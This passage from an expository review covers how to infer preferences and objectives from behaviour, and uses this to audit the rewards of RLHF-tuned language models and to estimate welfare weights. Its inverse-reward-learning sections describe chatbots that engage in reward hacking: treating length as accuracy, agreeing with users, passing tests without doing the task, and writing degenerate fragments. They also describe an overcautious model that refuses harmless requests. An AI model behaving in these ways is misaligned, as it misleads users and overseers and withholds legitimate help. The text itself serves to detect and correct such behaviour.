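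The service can see that B's accounts are inactive and can use their old choices, but it has no such data on a group that never joined. Members of that group may find the videos dull, or they may like them and stay away because they know they would watch too many. The model predicts no visits in either case.

Surveys of users also often miss people who rarely or never use the service. Milli and colleagues recruited people who used Twitter at least a few times a week, and Gauthier and colleagues recruited people who used X several times a month. Stray and colleagues analysed 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, leaving out those who removed it within a week or completed no survey, though they found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed. To learn what the missing groups want, an analyst has to sample from the whole population the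 service could reach, including former users and people who have never tried it.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Behaviour may be a poor guide to what people want even when they are not acting on impulse, as when raters compare AI answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of these raters' picks may not express a stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Other studies found people choosing one option over another and then rating the rejected option higher.

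Ghafouri and colleagues divide answers into four types. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. A rater may form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The question may be flawed, for example because "helpful" means informative to one person and comforting to another. Or the answer may reflect a real preference, which should be stable over time and across rewordings of the question, and should predict what the person does.

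Developers can repeat the same comparison in a later session, reword it without changing its meaning, and randomise which answer comes first. None of these tests would reveal that raters consistently understand "helpful" differently from one another, so developers also have to compare groups' answers to several questions about the same quality, or ask raters what they took the word to mean. If two groups disagree only about what the word means, fitting a separate reward model to each would preserve a misunderstanding that a clearer question could remove.

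Inconsistency alone is weak evidence that a rater has no preference. Under the softmax rule, a rater with a weight of 1.0 gives the same answer to a repeated comparison 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a rater who answers at random. Telling the two apart would take about 90 repeated comparisons from one rater. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that picking A three times in four can reflect a real but weak preference, and that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

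In two collections of ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but the reversals don't show which verdict was right. If one user group is less consistent, perhaps because it is working in a second language, the same filter would remove much of that group's influence.

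### Asking stakeholders directly

Another option is to stop inferring rewards from behaviour and ask people for them. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, propose a general procedure for decisions that affect several stakeholders. Each stakeholder scores combinations of an action and its outcome from 0 to 1, and a model learns to fill in the scores they didn't give. A second model predicts the outcome of each action. Together they give each stakeholder's expected reward,

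$$\mathbb{E}[R_i(a)]=\sum_{o}P(o\mid x,a)\,R_i(x,a,o),$$

where $x$ describes the case, $a$ is the action and $o$ the outcome. A compromise rule then picks an action.

One of their test cases is a loan decision involving a bank, an applicant and a regulator. Suppose the bank scores a full loan at 1 if the applicant repays it all, 0.5 if they repay part and 0 if they repay nothing, and the predicted chances of these outcomes are 20, 20 and 60 per cent. The bank's expected reward from a full loan is then 0.3. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

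| Action | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Smaller loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Maximising the stakeholders' total benefit leads to the full loan, while maximin, which makes the worst-off stakeholder as well off as possible, leads to the smaller one. Vineis and colleagues let the system's users choose among such rules by weighting measures like accuracy, profit and fairness. In their tests, rules that considered only one party or only the predicted outcome tended to be the most accurate, while the compromise rules were fairer and recommended a wider variety of actions.

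No bank, applicant or regulator took part. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves, based on plausible motives, and added random noise. The tests therefore show what the procedure does with a given set of rewards, but not whether real stakeholders could supply them. Although everything is scored from 0 to 1, the parties' scores may not share a unit, which is also a problem with inferred rewards.

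The procedure also relies on honest answers, and Vineis and colleagues leave dishonest ones to future work. In the loan example, the applicant could get the full loan by falsely claiming that a smaller loan is worth only 0.2, because the smaller loan's lowest score would then drop below the full loan's and maximin would select the full loan.

Some evidence from real users suggests that asking people what they want helps. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people compared a feed built from an interview about what they wanted with a baseline feed. They preferred the interview feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline 29 per cent, with no preference in the rest. When people used a structured manual method instead, the split was 33 to 28, which was not a significant preference, so the method of asking may matter as much as asking at all.

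### The case for behavioural data

Survey answers have faults too. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more, because answers may not predict what people do and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. For example, people can say they want more documentaries without having to watch any. Answers are also scarcer than clicks, especially for small groups. If a service fills the gaps with predictions based on everyone's answers, it reintroduces the problems of a pooled estimate.

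The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on the method. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then asked them to divide ten coins among the posts to reflect their ideal feed. It counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or less. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so someone with almost no preference could easily be counted as having a gap. Behaviour in a single minute also reflects what catches the eye, which may be a poor guide to how people use a feed over a month.

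Services can combine behaviour with survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms reported that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Survey answers can also show which behaviour to trust for which group. If replies signal interest in one group and irritation in another, a service can estimate the value of a reply separately for each, provided that enough members of both groups answer the survey.

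Some behaviour is also more deliberate than the rest. In the two-system model, system 1 can prolong a session but only system 2 decides to start one, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than minutes watched. A service could switch off autoplay for a random sample of each group. If sessions became shorter but people came back just as often, the lost viewing was probably worth little to them. But habit and notifications also bring people back, so the service would still need to ask some of them whether they were glad they came.

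## How can a trained agent's objective be inferred from what it does?

Once a service has estimated what its users want, it can check whether its recommender pursues the same thing. To do so, it treats the recommender's decisions as the behaviour to explain and infers the objective they imply.

Developers who wrote the training reward themselves may still need to infer the agent's objective, because training can produce a policy that favours something else, as with the recommender that was rewarded for minutes watched but ranked items by clicks. Suppose that on some screens this recommender can show either a documentary that users open 30 per cent of the time and watch for ten minutes, or a clip that they open 60 per cent of the time and watch for four. The documentary brings in an average of 3 minutes each time it is shown, and the clip 2.4. If the recommender shows the clip on 80 per cent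 of these screens, its decisions fit a reward for clicks better than a reward for minutes. It may have learned to favour clicks because clicks and minutes nearly always went together in the training data, or it may favour minutes but overestimate how long people watch clips. We can't tell which from these decisions, just as we couldn't tell from users' choices whether they were impatient or held a mistaken belief.

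A chatbot's training reward may be hard to interpret even when it is known, because it is usually a reward model, a large network with no readable formula. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that learned to treat length as a sign of accuracy, agreement with the user as a sign of helpfulness, or passing software tests as a substitute for doing the task. These are examples of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

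### What tuning changed

A chatbot's prompt is the situation and its answer is the action. Most of what it writes reflects its earlier training on ordinary text, so analysts compare the tuned model with a baseline, usually the same model before RLHF. If the tuned model is the best policy for the usual RLHF objective, the rewards of two answers to the same prompt differ by

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\tau\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2\mid x)}\right],$$

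where $\tau$ is the penalty for moving away from the baseline. In the earlier example, a chatbot that wrote concise answers half the time did so 96 per cent of the time after training with $\tau=0.1$. The odds of a concise answer rose from 1 to 24, so the implied lead is $0.1\times\ln 24$, or 0.32, which is the lead in the reward model that trained it. Had the baseline already been concise 90 per cent of the time, the same tuned behaviour would imply a lead of only 0.10.

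An outsider who doesn't know $\tau$ can't recover the scale of the rewards. As with raters' picks, the formula gives only reward differences between answers to the same prompt. Looking at single words instead of whole answers also brings back the ambiguity from potential shaping. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that the log-probabilities of a model trained on example answers split into a reward for each word or word fragment plus a shaping term.

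### Two small language models

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues made one of the first attempts to reconstruct a language model's training goal. They used RLHF to train two models from Pythia, a family of open research models, to write less toxic text. The models had 70 million and 410 million parameters, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by fitting a weighted sum of the numbers the untuned model uses to represent a text. The fit favoured weights that scored non-toxic texts above toxic ones, with a heavier penalty for pairs in the wrong order.

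On 500 held-out internet comments, half of them toxic, the inferred rewards identified the toxic ones with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues report that this was slightly better than the true reward. The higher accuracy is useful for detecting toxicity, but a perfect copy of the true reward would have made the same mistakes and been equally accurate. Accuracy against human labels therefore measures only indirectly whether the method recovered the reward that trained the agent.

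They also used the inferred rewards to train the models afresh. The table shows how often the resulting models produced toxic text in response to a standard set of prompts.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| RLHF with a reward inferred from a poorly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

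For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the true one. The original training had hardly reduced the larger model's toxicity, so there was little improvement to reproduce. Yet the reward inferred from the larger model was better at spotting toxic comments than the one inferred from the smaller model. Such a small change in behaviour is unlikely to have carried that much information about toxicity, so much of the accuracy probably came from how the researchers had sorted the fitting data into toxic and non-toxic texts.

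The method failed on models whose RLHF had gone badly. For the smaller of these, accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect poor training. But an auditor who gets accuracy near chance can't tell whether the agent has no clear objective or the method failed to find it.

Even the successful fits produced different reward functions. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the estimate after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the estimates for the smaller model classified comments about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. All the estimates came from the same data and differed only in when the fitting stopped. No person or group held any of them, so the researchers are mistaken to interpret the spread as a range of human preferences from which a developer can choose.

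### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, used Bayesian IRL to infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. They tested it on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. As before, they tuned each model with a known toxicity classifier so that they could check the result.

The audit starts by collecting two continuations of each prompt, one from the tuned model and one from its baseline, each about 20 words or word fragments long. The analyst labels the tuned model's text $o^+$ and treats it as preferred to the baseline's text $o^-$, though the model itself never compares the two.

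The program then fits a reward. A fixed network turns each text into a list of numbers $\phi(o)$, and the reward is their weighted sum, $\theta^\top\phi(o)$. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. The Bradley-Terry model, with choice consistency fixed in advance, turns the difference between the two texts' rewards into the probability that $o^+$ is preferred. The program approximates the posterior (the updated distribution over the weights) with a separate bell curve for each weight, rather than drawing samples from it.

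Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal batches and updated the distribution on one batch at a time, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the region where the plausible weights lie, fell in every round.

The table gives the final results for Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, including results from a second experiment in which the true objective was an existing reward model for helpfulness.

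| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the tuned model's text scores higher | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| Chance that a good text outscores a bad one | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standardised separation | 1.325 | 1.821 | – | – |

The standardised separation is the gap between the average inferred rewards of non-toxic and toxic texts, divided by the spread within each kind. A separation of 1.325 is large, but the two kinds still overlap. If the rewards follow bell curves, a random toxic text gets a higher reward than a random non-toxic one about 17 per cent of the time at that separation, and about 10 per cent of the time at 1.821. For helpfulness, the pairwise accuracy was 0.725, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An eightfold increase in model size added only 0.004.

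The inferred reward may also include more than toxicity. On high-risk prompts, at most about 26 per cent of the baselines' continuations were toxic. A judge who noticed only whether a text was toxic, and guessed when the two texts did not differ in that respect, would pick the tuned model's text in about 63 per cent of pairs. The inferred reward ranked the tuned model's text higher in 75 per cent. It might reflect milder degrees of toxicity, which the classifier also scores, or habits of style the model picked up during tuning.

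### Stress tests and retraining

An auditor needs to know when not to trust the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and checked whether the reward became more uncertain for the resulting texts. Ranking texts by uncertainty placed a text from an altered prompt above one from an unaltered prompt 86 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 71 per cent for the average inferred reward and 55 to 58 per cent for an ordinary toxicity score. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the data used to fit the reward, and concluded that the method reliably flags unfamiliar inputs.

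Most of that correlation follows from the formula for the reward. If weight $j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$ and the approximation treats the weights as independent, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[\theta^\top\phi(o)]=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2.$$

The researchers had centred the features on the fitting data, so this sum grows as a text moves away from the centre, whether or not the average weights are right. The variance is useful for flagging unusual text, but the comparison doesn't show that it works better than measuring distance from the centre directly.

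A harder test of an inferred reward is to train a model on it. Bou and colleagues used the average weights from each round as the reward for RLHF on the baseline, and compared the results with training on the true classifier. Estimates from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the model's sentences stayed fluent and relevant. The first-round estimate led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", and ended up more toxic than the models trained on later estimates.

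This failure shows why a reward that sorts existing texts well may still be unsafe to optimise. The reward was fitted to texts written by two fairly normal models. Optimisation searches for whatever scores highest, including strange fragments that were never in the data and whose scores the fit did not constrain.

### What a narrow posterior means

Bou and colleagues treat the shrinking posterior as evidence that the audit is resolving the ambiguity between reward functions. In one comparison, five rounds of updating gave a narrower posterior than a single round, with a log-determinant of −897 against −196. Pairwise accuracy was 0.752 with five rounds and 0.760 with one, although scores for single texts improved. If the single round used a fifth of the data, the five-round posterior was narrower at least partly because it used more data. If the single round used all of the data, exact Bayesian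 updating would have given the same posterior both ways, so the difference comes from the approximation.

A posterior also narrows when the model is wrong. In the earlier log, half the choices came from people with a weight of 2.9 on documentaries and half from people with a weight of 0.04. After 10,000 choices, a model with one shared weight has a posterior centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, although nobody has a weight near 1.0.

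In the Bradley-Terry model with one weight, a given number of choices produces a narrower posterior when the choices contradict each other more, although Bou and colleagues expect contradictory evidence to widen it. The standard error after $n$ choices is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the predicted share of choices for one option. For 100 choices it is 0.46 if they split 95–5, 0.23 if they split 73–27, and 0.20 if they split 50–50, so choosing at random gives the narrowest posterior of the three. This happens because contradictory choices pull the estimated weight towards zero, where each further choice gives the most information about it. A narrow posterior means only that there are plenty of data for estimating the weight in the chosen model, so the analyst still needs to check the model against behaviour that was not used to fit it.

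The known classifier provided such a check in these experiments, but it also made the task easier than a real audit. The true objective was a single score for a piece of text, the researchers chose prompts to reveal it, and training had pushed the models hard towards it. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour. An auditor of an unfamiliar chatbot wouldn't know which prompts to use. An audit using prompts about toxicity could miss an objective that affects only medical advice.

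### Breaking the reward into features

When the recovered reward is itself a network, the auditor still has only an opaque score. Beigi and colleagues try to break the reward into readable parts. They first train a network to pick out the tuned model's answer to a prompt from a set of five, where the other four come from the baseline model. The softmax rule turns the network's scores for the five answers into probabilities. The method needs only samples from the two models, because the baseline's probabilities cancel out.

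They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the numbers in another network's layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Since the last step of the reward network is a weighted sum, its score $R$ splits into one contribution per feature:

$$R(x,y)\approx\sum_i\omega_i f_i(x,y)+c.$$

Suppose an answer scores 2.0, with 1.1 from a feature that responds to relevant facts, 0.6 from one that responds to restating the question, and 0.3 from one that responds to caveats. To find the features behind reward hacking, the method needs examples of answers that scored well for bad reasons. If the restatement feature usually contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but averages 0.6 in the hacked examples, its average there is 2.5 standard deviations above normal. The method flags every feature that raises the reward on these examples and whose average contribution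 is more than two standard deviations above normal.

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with each of five existing reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case, but only one of the five reached that. When they trained the baseline on the inferred reward, a language model used as a judge chose the new model's answers over the original tuned model's 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference.

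For a model that wrote too much, the method flagged 22 features, which the researchers grouped into elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging. Across three kinds of hacking, a score built from the flagged features ranked hacked answers above normal ones 86 to 91 per cent of the time. The training reward did so 68 to 72 per cent of the time, and simple rules such as answer length did so 58 to 79 per cent of the time. Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent and raised refusals of harmful ones from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

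The repair is the best evidence that the flagged features mattered, because changing their reward changed the behaviour they were supposed to explain. The features' labels are less certain, because a language model wrote them after reading the passages from the hacked examples that activated each feature most. A feature with a wider role could therefore still get a label that sounds like hacking. The method also requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the problem, so it can explain a kind of hacking that somebody has already noticed but, as Beigi and colleagues admit, is of limited use for unexpected kinds.

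Another option is to make the reward readable from the start. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write and improve short programs that serve as the reward function for an expert's recorded behaviour. An auditor can read and run these programs, but the tests covered simulated robots, grid worlds and phone tasks, not the objectives of chatbots.

### Comparing an inferred reward with a declared one

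Developers often declare an objective, and an auditor needs a way to compare it with the inferred one. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023) that doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but can make the numerical difference huge, while reversing the sign of very small rewards reverses the ranking but hardly changes the numbers.

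Their remedy is to standardise both reward functions before measuring the distance. One way to remove potential shaping is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, calculate the long-run value $V^\pi$ of each situation under it, and replace the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Averaging over next situations $s'$ also removes differences in how a reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. Dividing the result by its overall size then removes differences in scale.

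In the video app example from the section on what behaviour cannot settle, one user enjoyed episodes and another hated leaving a series, but their choices were identical. Let $\pi$ be the policy of always staying on the current page, with a discount factor of 0.5. For the user who enjoys episodes, the series page is worth 2 and the home page 0. For the user who hates leaving, both pages are worth 0.

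| Click | Enjoys episodes | Hates leaving | Either one, standardised for shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home page: stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home page: open a series | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Series page: play the next episode | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Series page: go back | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The distance between the two reward functions is therefore zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward function in that environment, and that a large distance makes a serious loss possible.

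The distance also ignores the scale of the rewards, which matters for people. After the redesign that sent users home after every episode, the standardised rewards are (0, 0.5, 0, −1) for the first user and (0, 1, 0, −2) for the second. The distance is still zero because they differ only in scale, but the first user plays the next episode 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent. Ignoring scale makes sense for an agent that always takes the best action, but when choices are noisy, two groups at distance zero can still differ in how strongly they want something.

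An earlier measure, EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), also ignores scale and shaping. In tests, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments. But EPIC doesn't account for which situations can follow an action. In the video app, it might include the reward for clicking "back" and landing on another episode, which can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward can be inaccurate in such cases because its training data never included them. STARC uses the environment's actual transitions, so an auditor has to know or estimate them.

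Single answers to prompts have no shaping to remove. To compare two sets of scores, the calculation subtracts each set's average, divides each set by the sum of its absolute values, and adds up the absolute differences between them. The result ranges from 0, for sets that differ only in level or scale, to 2, for sets that are exactly opposite.

Besides measuring a distance, an auditor can test whether the inferred reward predicts decisions held back from the fit, or train a new agent on it and compare behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) used all three tests on models tuned to reduce toxicity. Its method gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward estimate gets wrong or scores almost equally. It can find these pairs from the estimate alone or by also using true toxicity labels. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

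| Method (maximum entropy) | Chance that a good text outscores a bad one | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, no labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on failures, true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The version without labels predicted best but was the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that it came closest, but their figures contradict this. If the scores follow bell curves, its distance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 for standard IRL and 0.80 for the version with labels. An auditor of an unknown system would have neither the labels nor the true reward, and so would probably choose the version that predicted best.

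The retraining test used a different small model. About 6 per cent of its outputs were toxic when it was trained with the new method's reward, 9 per cent with the standard method's reward and 4 per cent with the true reward. So an inferred reward can be useful for training but differ from the original in ways that matter.

Success in retraining is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent's behaviour can be reproduced without knowing what it was optimising. The two users of the video app have different reward functions, but an agent trained on either would behave the same way in that app. The penalty for moving away from the baseline also keeps a retrained chatbot close to familiar text, where errors in the reward may not show. Beigi and colleagues matched their tuned model slightly better with direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the pairs without fitting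 a separate reward, than with their inferred reward.

Held-out prediction is the test most auditors will be able to use, because the others require a true reward or a new training run. It is more demanding when the held-out decisions come from situations where rival objectives would lead to different choices. For the recommender at the start of this section, these are screens where the item with more clicks brings fewer minutes. A large distance between the inferred and declared objectives is harder to interpret, because the agent may not be pursuing the declared objective or the inference may be wrong. The auditor can check the inference method by applying it to a similar agent with a known objective.

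### One objective for everybody

All these studies recover a single overall objective without breaking it down by group. A comment gets the same toxicity score whoever reads it, and the helpfulness score doesn't record whom an answer helps. The chatbot that came to write concise answers 96 per cent of the time would give the same answers whether all its raters slightly preferred concise ones or a large minority strongly preferred detail. An analyst who wants to know whose preferences the chatbot serves therefore also needs each group's reward function.

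## How much weight does an agent give to each group?

A recommender may give group A more of what it wants because A's enjoyment counts for more in its decisions, or because A has more to gain. To tell these apart, an analyst needs to know what each decision was worth to each group, which is what the group reward functions estimate. The agent's objective can then be written as a weighted sum of them:

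$$R_{\text{agent}}(s,a)=\sum_g w_g\,r_g(s,a).$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward function of group $g$, inferred from its members' behaviour, and $w_g$ is the group weight, which economists call a welfare weight. The weight measures how much a gain to that group counts in the agent's decisions, relative to an equal gain to another group.

A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites, gives a classical argument for adding rewards up in this way. If a social ranking of uncertain prospects obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then it must rank them by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. A recommender need not satisfy those axioms, so the weighted sum is still an assumption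 about the agent.

### One slot and two groups

Suppose a video app has one slot on a shared page. One item is worth 3 to group A and nothing to group B, and another is worth 1 to B and nothing to A. If the agent is indifferent between them, then $3w_A = w_B$, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights it gives the groups, so B's weight is three times A's. An agent that treats the groups identically can therefore weight them very unequally.

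The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose the agent follows the softmax rule and gives the slot to A 73 per cent of the time. This means only that $3w_A-w_B$ is about 1.0, and many pairs of weights satisfy that equation. A different kind of slot, worth 1 to A and 2 to B, separates them:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | A gets a slot worth 3 to A, 1 to B | A gets a slot worth 1 to A, 2 to B |
|---|---|---|---|
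| 0.33 | 0 | 73% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 5% |

The agent in the top row ignores B, the one in the middle weighs A's and B's gains equally, and the one at the bottom counts B's gains double. All three favour A on the original slot.

An analyst who has observed many of the agent's decisions can fit the weights by ordinary IRL, using each group's reward as a feature. The fitting raises B's weight if B got more reward from those decisions than the current weights predict. An agent that always takes its best option reveals less, because each decision only sets a bound on the weights. For example, if the agent gives A a slot worth 3 to A and 1 to B, then B's weight is at most three times A's.

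These weights depend on measuring both groups' rewards in the same unit, which we can't infer from their behaviour. If we double B's reward scale, the original slot is worth 2 to B instead of 1, and the indifferent agent's ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. If we make the scale six times the original, B's weight is half of A's. The agent's decisions are the same in each case, so whether it seems to favour B depends on the unit the analyst chose.

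Some comparisons don't need a common unit. If an update to the recommender cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.5, doubling B's scale changes those figures to 1.5 and 0.75, and the ratio still falls by half. An auditor can therefore show that one version of an agent gives B relatively less weight than another version, even when nobody can say which version treats the groups equally. A weight of zero also stays zero in any unit.

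### Auditing a poverty programme

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), an economics paper, presents the fullest method for estimating such weights and tests it on PROGRESA. The Mexican government launched this programme in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about 20 dollars, if they regularly visited a doctor or kept their children in school. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on income, housing, language and other traits.

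Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much each household gained from the programme. Officials had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000, so comparing the two sets of villages shows the programme's effects. The researchers looked at consumption per person, sick days among young children and missed school days among older ones. For each outcome, they fitted a regression to data from 6,784 eligible households, letting the programme's effect vary with the household's traits. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16 per cent and reduced sick days by 0.165 per child, but hardly changed school attendance. The regressions also predict a gain $\Delta v_{ij}$ for each household $i$ and outcome $j$.

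They then looked for the weights that best explain the ranking. The value of treating household $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i=w(x_i)\Big(\alpha+\sum_j\beta_j\,\Delta v_{ij}\Big),\qquad w(x_i)=\prod_k\gamma_k^{\,x_{ik}}.$$

The household's weight $w(x_i)$ depends on its traits $x_i$, each of which multiplies the weight by some factor. Each $\beta_j$ measures how much an outcome counts, and $\alpha$, which is set to 1, is the value of giving a household the money regardless of its effect on those outcomes.

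To fit a ranking, they used the exploded logit, which treats it as a series of softmax choices. The household at the top was chosen from all of them, the next from those that remained, and so on:

$$L=\prod_i\frac{\exp(\Delta S_i)}{\sum_{k\,\text{ranked at or below}\,i}\exp(\Delta S_k)}.$$

If three households have values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the model ranks the first highest with a probability of 51 per cent and then the second above the third with a probability of 62 per cent, so the whole order has a probability of about 32 per cent. The fitting program adjusts the weights to make the order of all 7,767 households in the sample as probable as possible.

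If every trait that affects a household's gains could also affect its weight, the weights alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some details affect only the gains. For example, the numbers of men over 55 and of women aged 20 to 34 help to predict how much a household benefits, but officials are unlikely to have cared about a household more or less because of them. Comparing households that differ only in these details shows how closely the ranking follows gains. Comparing households with similar gains but different incomes or languages then shows which traits carry extra weight. In the example above, the slot worth 1 to A and 2 to B likewise changed the gains without changing the groups.

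### What the audit found

The table gives the logarithm of each trait's effect, so a positive number means higher priority or a higher weight. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents on how such a programme should rank households.

| Trait | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Weight implied by the 1999 ranking | Weight implied by the revised 2003 score | Weight stated by residents |
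|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.61 | −0.17 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each household member | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

Indigenous households ranked well above similar households because they gained more, especially in consumption. But an equal gain to an indigenous household had about 16 per cent less implied weight (95 per cent interval 4 to 20 per cent). Björkegren and colleagues also calculated the ranking that equal weights for all households would have produced. It would have raised indigenous households' priority from 0.61 to 1.99, so the actual programme favoured them much less than an egalitarian one that valued outcomes in the same way.

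Poorer, larger and less educated households had higher weights, even after the fit accounted for their gains. Residents broadly agreed with the direction of these preferences, although their answers for income and household size are also consistent with no preference. They disagreed with the 1999 ranking about indigenous households, whom they wanted to favour, as VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) points out. The 2003 score was closer to their answers. But the survey took place more than twenty years after the original ranking, so it can't show whether the programme matched public opinion at the time.

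The negative weight on indigenous households is less certain than its interval suggests. It becomes positive if the researchers measure consumption in pesos rather than logarithms, or if they use only the yes-or-no decision about who was eligible. Even then, it is smaller relative to the weights on other traits than the ranking alone would suggest. It is therefore safer to conclude that the ranking overstates how much the programme favoured these households.

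The inferred weights depend on whether gains are measured in pesos or logarithms. Suppose one household's consumption rises from 100 to 120 pesos per person and another's from 200 to 230. The second gains more in pesos, but the first gains more in logarithms, 0.18 against 0.14. If a programme that cares only about consumption gains ranks the two households equally, the first household's weight is 1.5 times the second's in pesos but about three quarters of it in logarithms. Using logarithms means treating a given percentage increase as worth the same to everybody, rich or poor. Björkegren and colleagues chose logarithms because earlier research on self-reported wellbeing in Mexico was consistent with that assumption, but the ranking can't confirm the choice.

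Households decide for themselves how to spend the money. If the programme simply trusted their judgement, the fit would put all the value on the transfer itself, $\alpha$, and none on outcomes such as consumption. Instead, it put about 55 per cent of the programme's average value on the transfer, 45 per cent on consumption and less than 1 per cent on health and schooling. The researchers conclude that the programme valued consumption more than the households did. VoxDev suggests that officials may have favoured households that would spend the money over those that would save it, because they worried that parents spent too little on their children.

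### From classifiers to weights

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, apply a similar inversion to classifiers, the programs that sort people into those who get a loan or a job interview and those who don't. They imagine a planner who divides a limited good among people to maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. At the best division, moving a little of the good from one person to another can't raise the total, so everyone's weighted gain from a little more must be the same. If $m_i$ is person $i$'s gain, then

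$$w_i=\frac{k}{m_i},$$

where $k$ depends on the planner's budget. A person who would gain three times as much from a little more credit, and doesn't get it, has a third of the weight.

Hu and Chen prove that, for any classifier, some set of weights makes its decisions optimal for such a planner. The weights describe how the decisions treat people, but because they always exist, finding them is not evidence that the developers intended them or that the training process optimized for them. The proof also assumes that everybody has the same utility function, and therefore that their utilities share a common unit.

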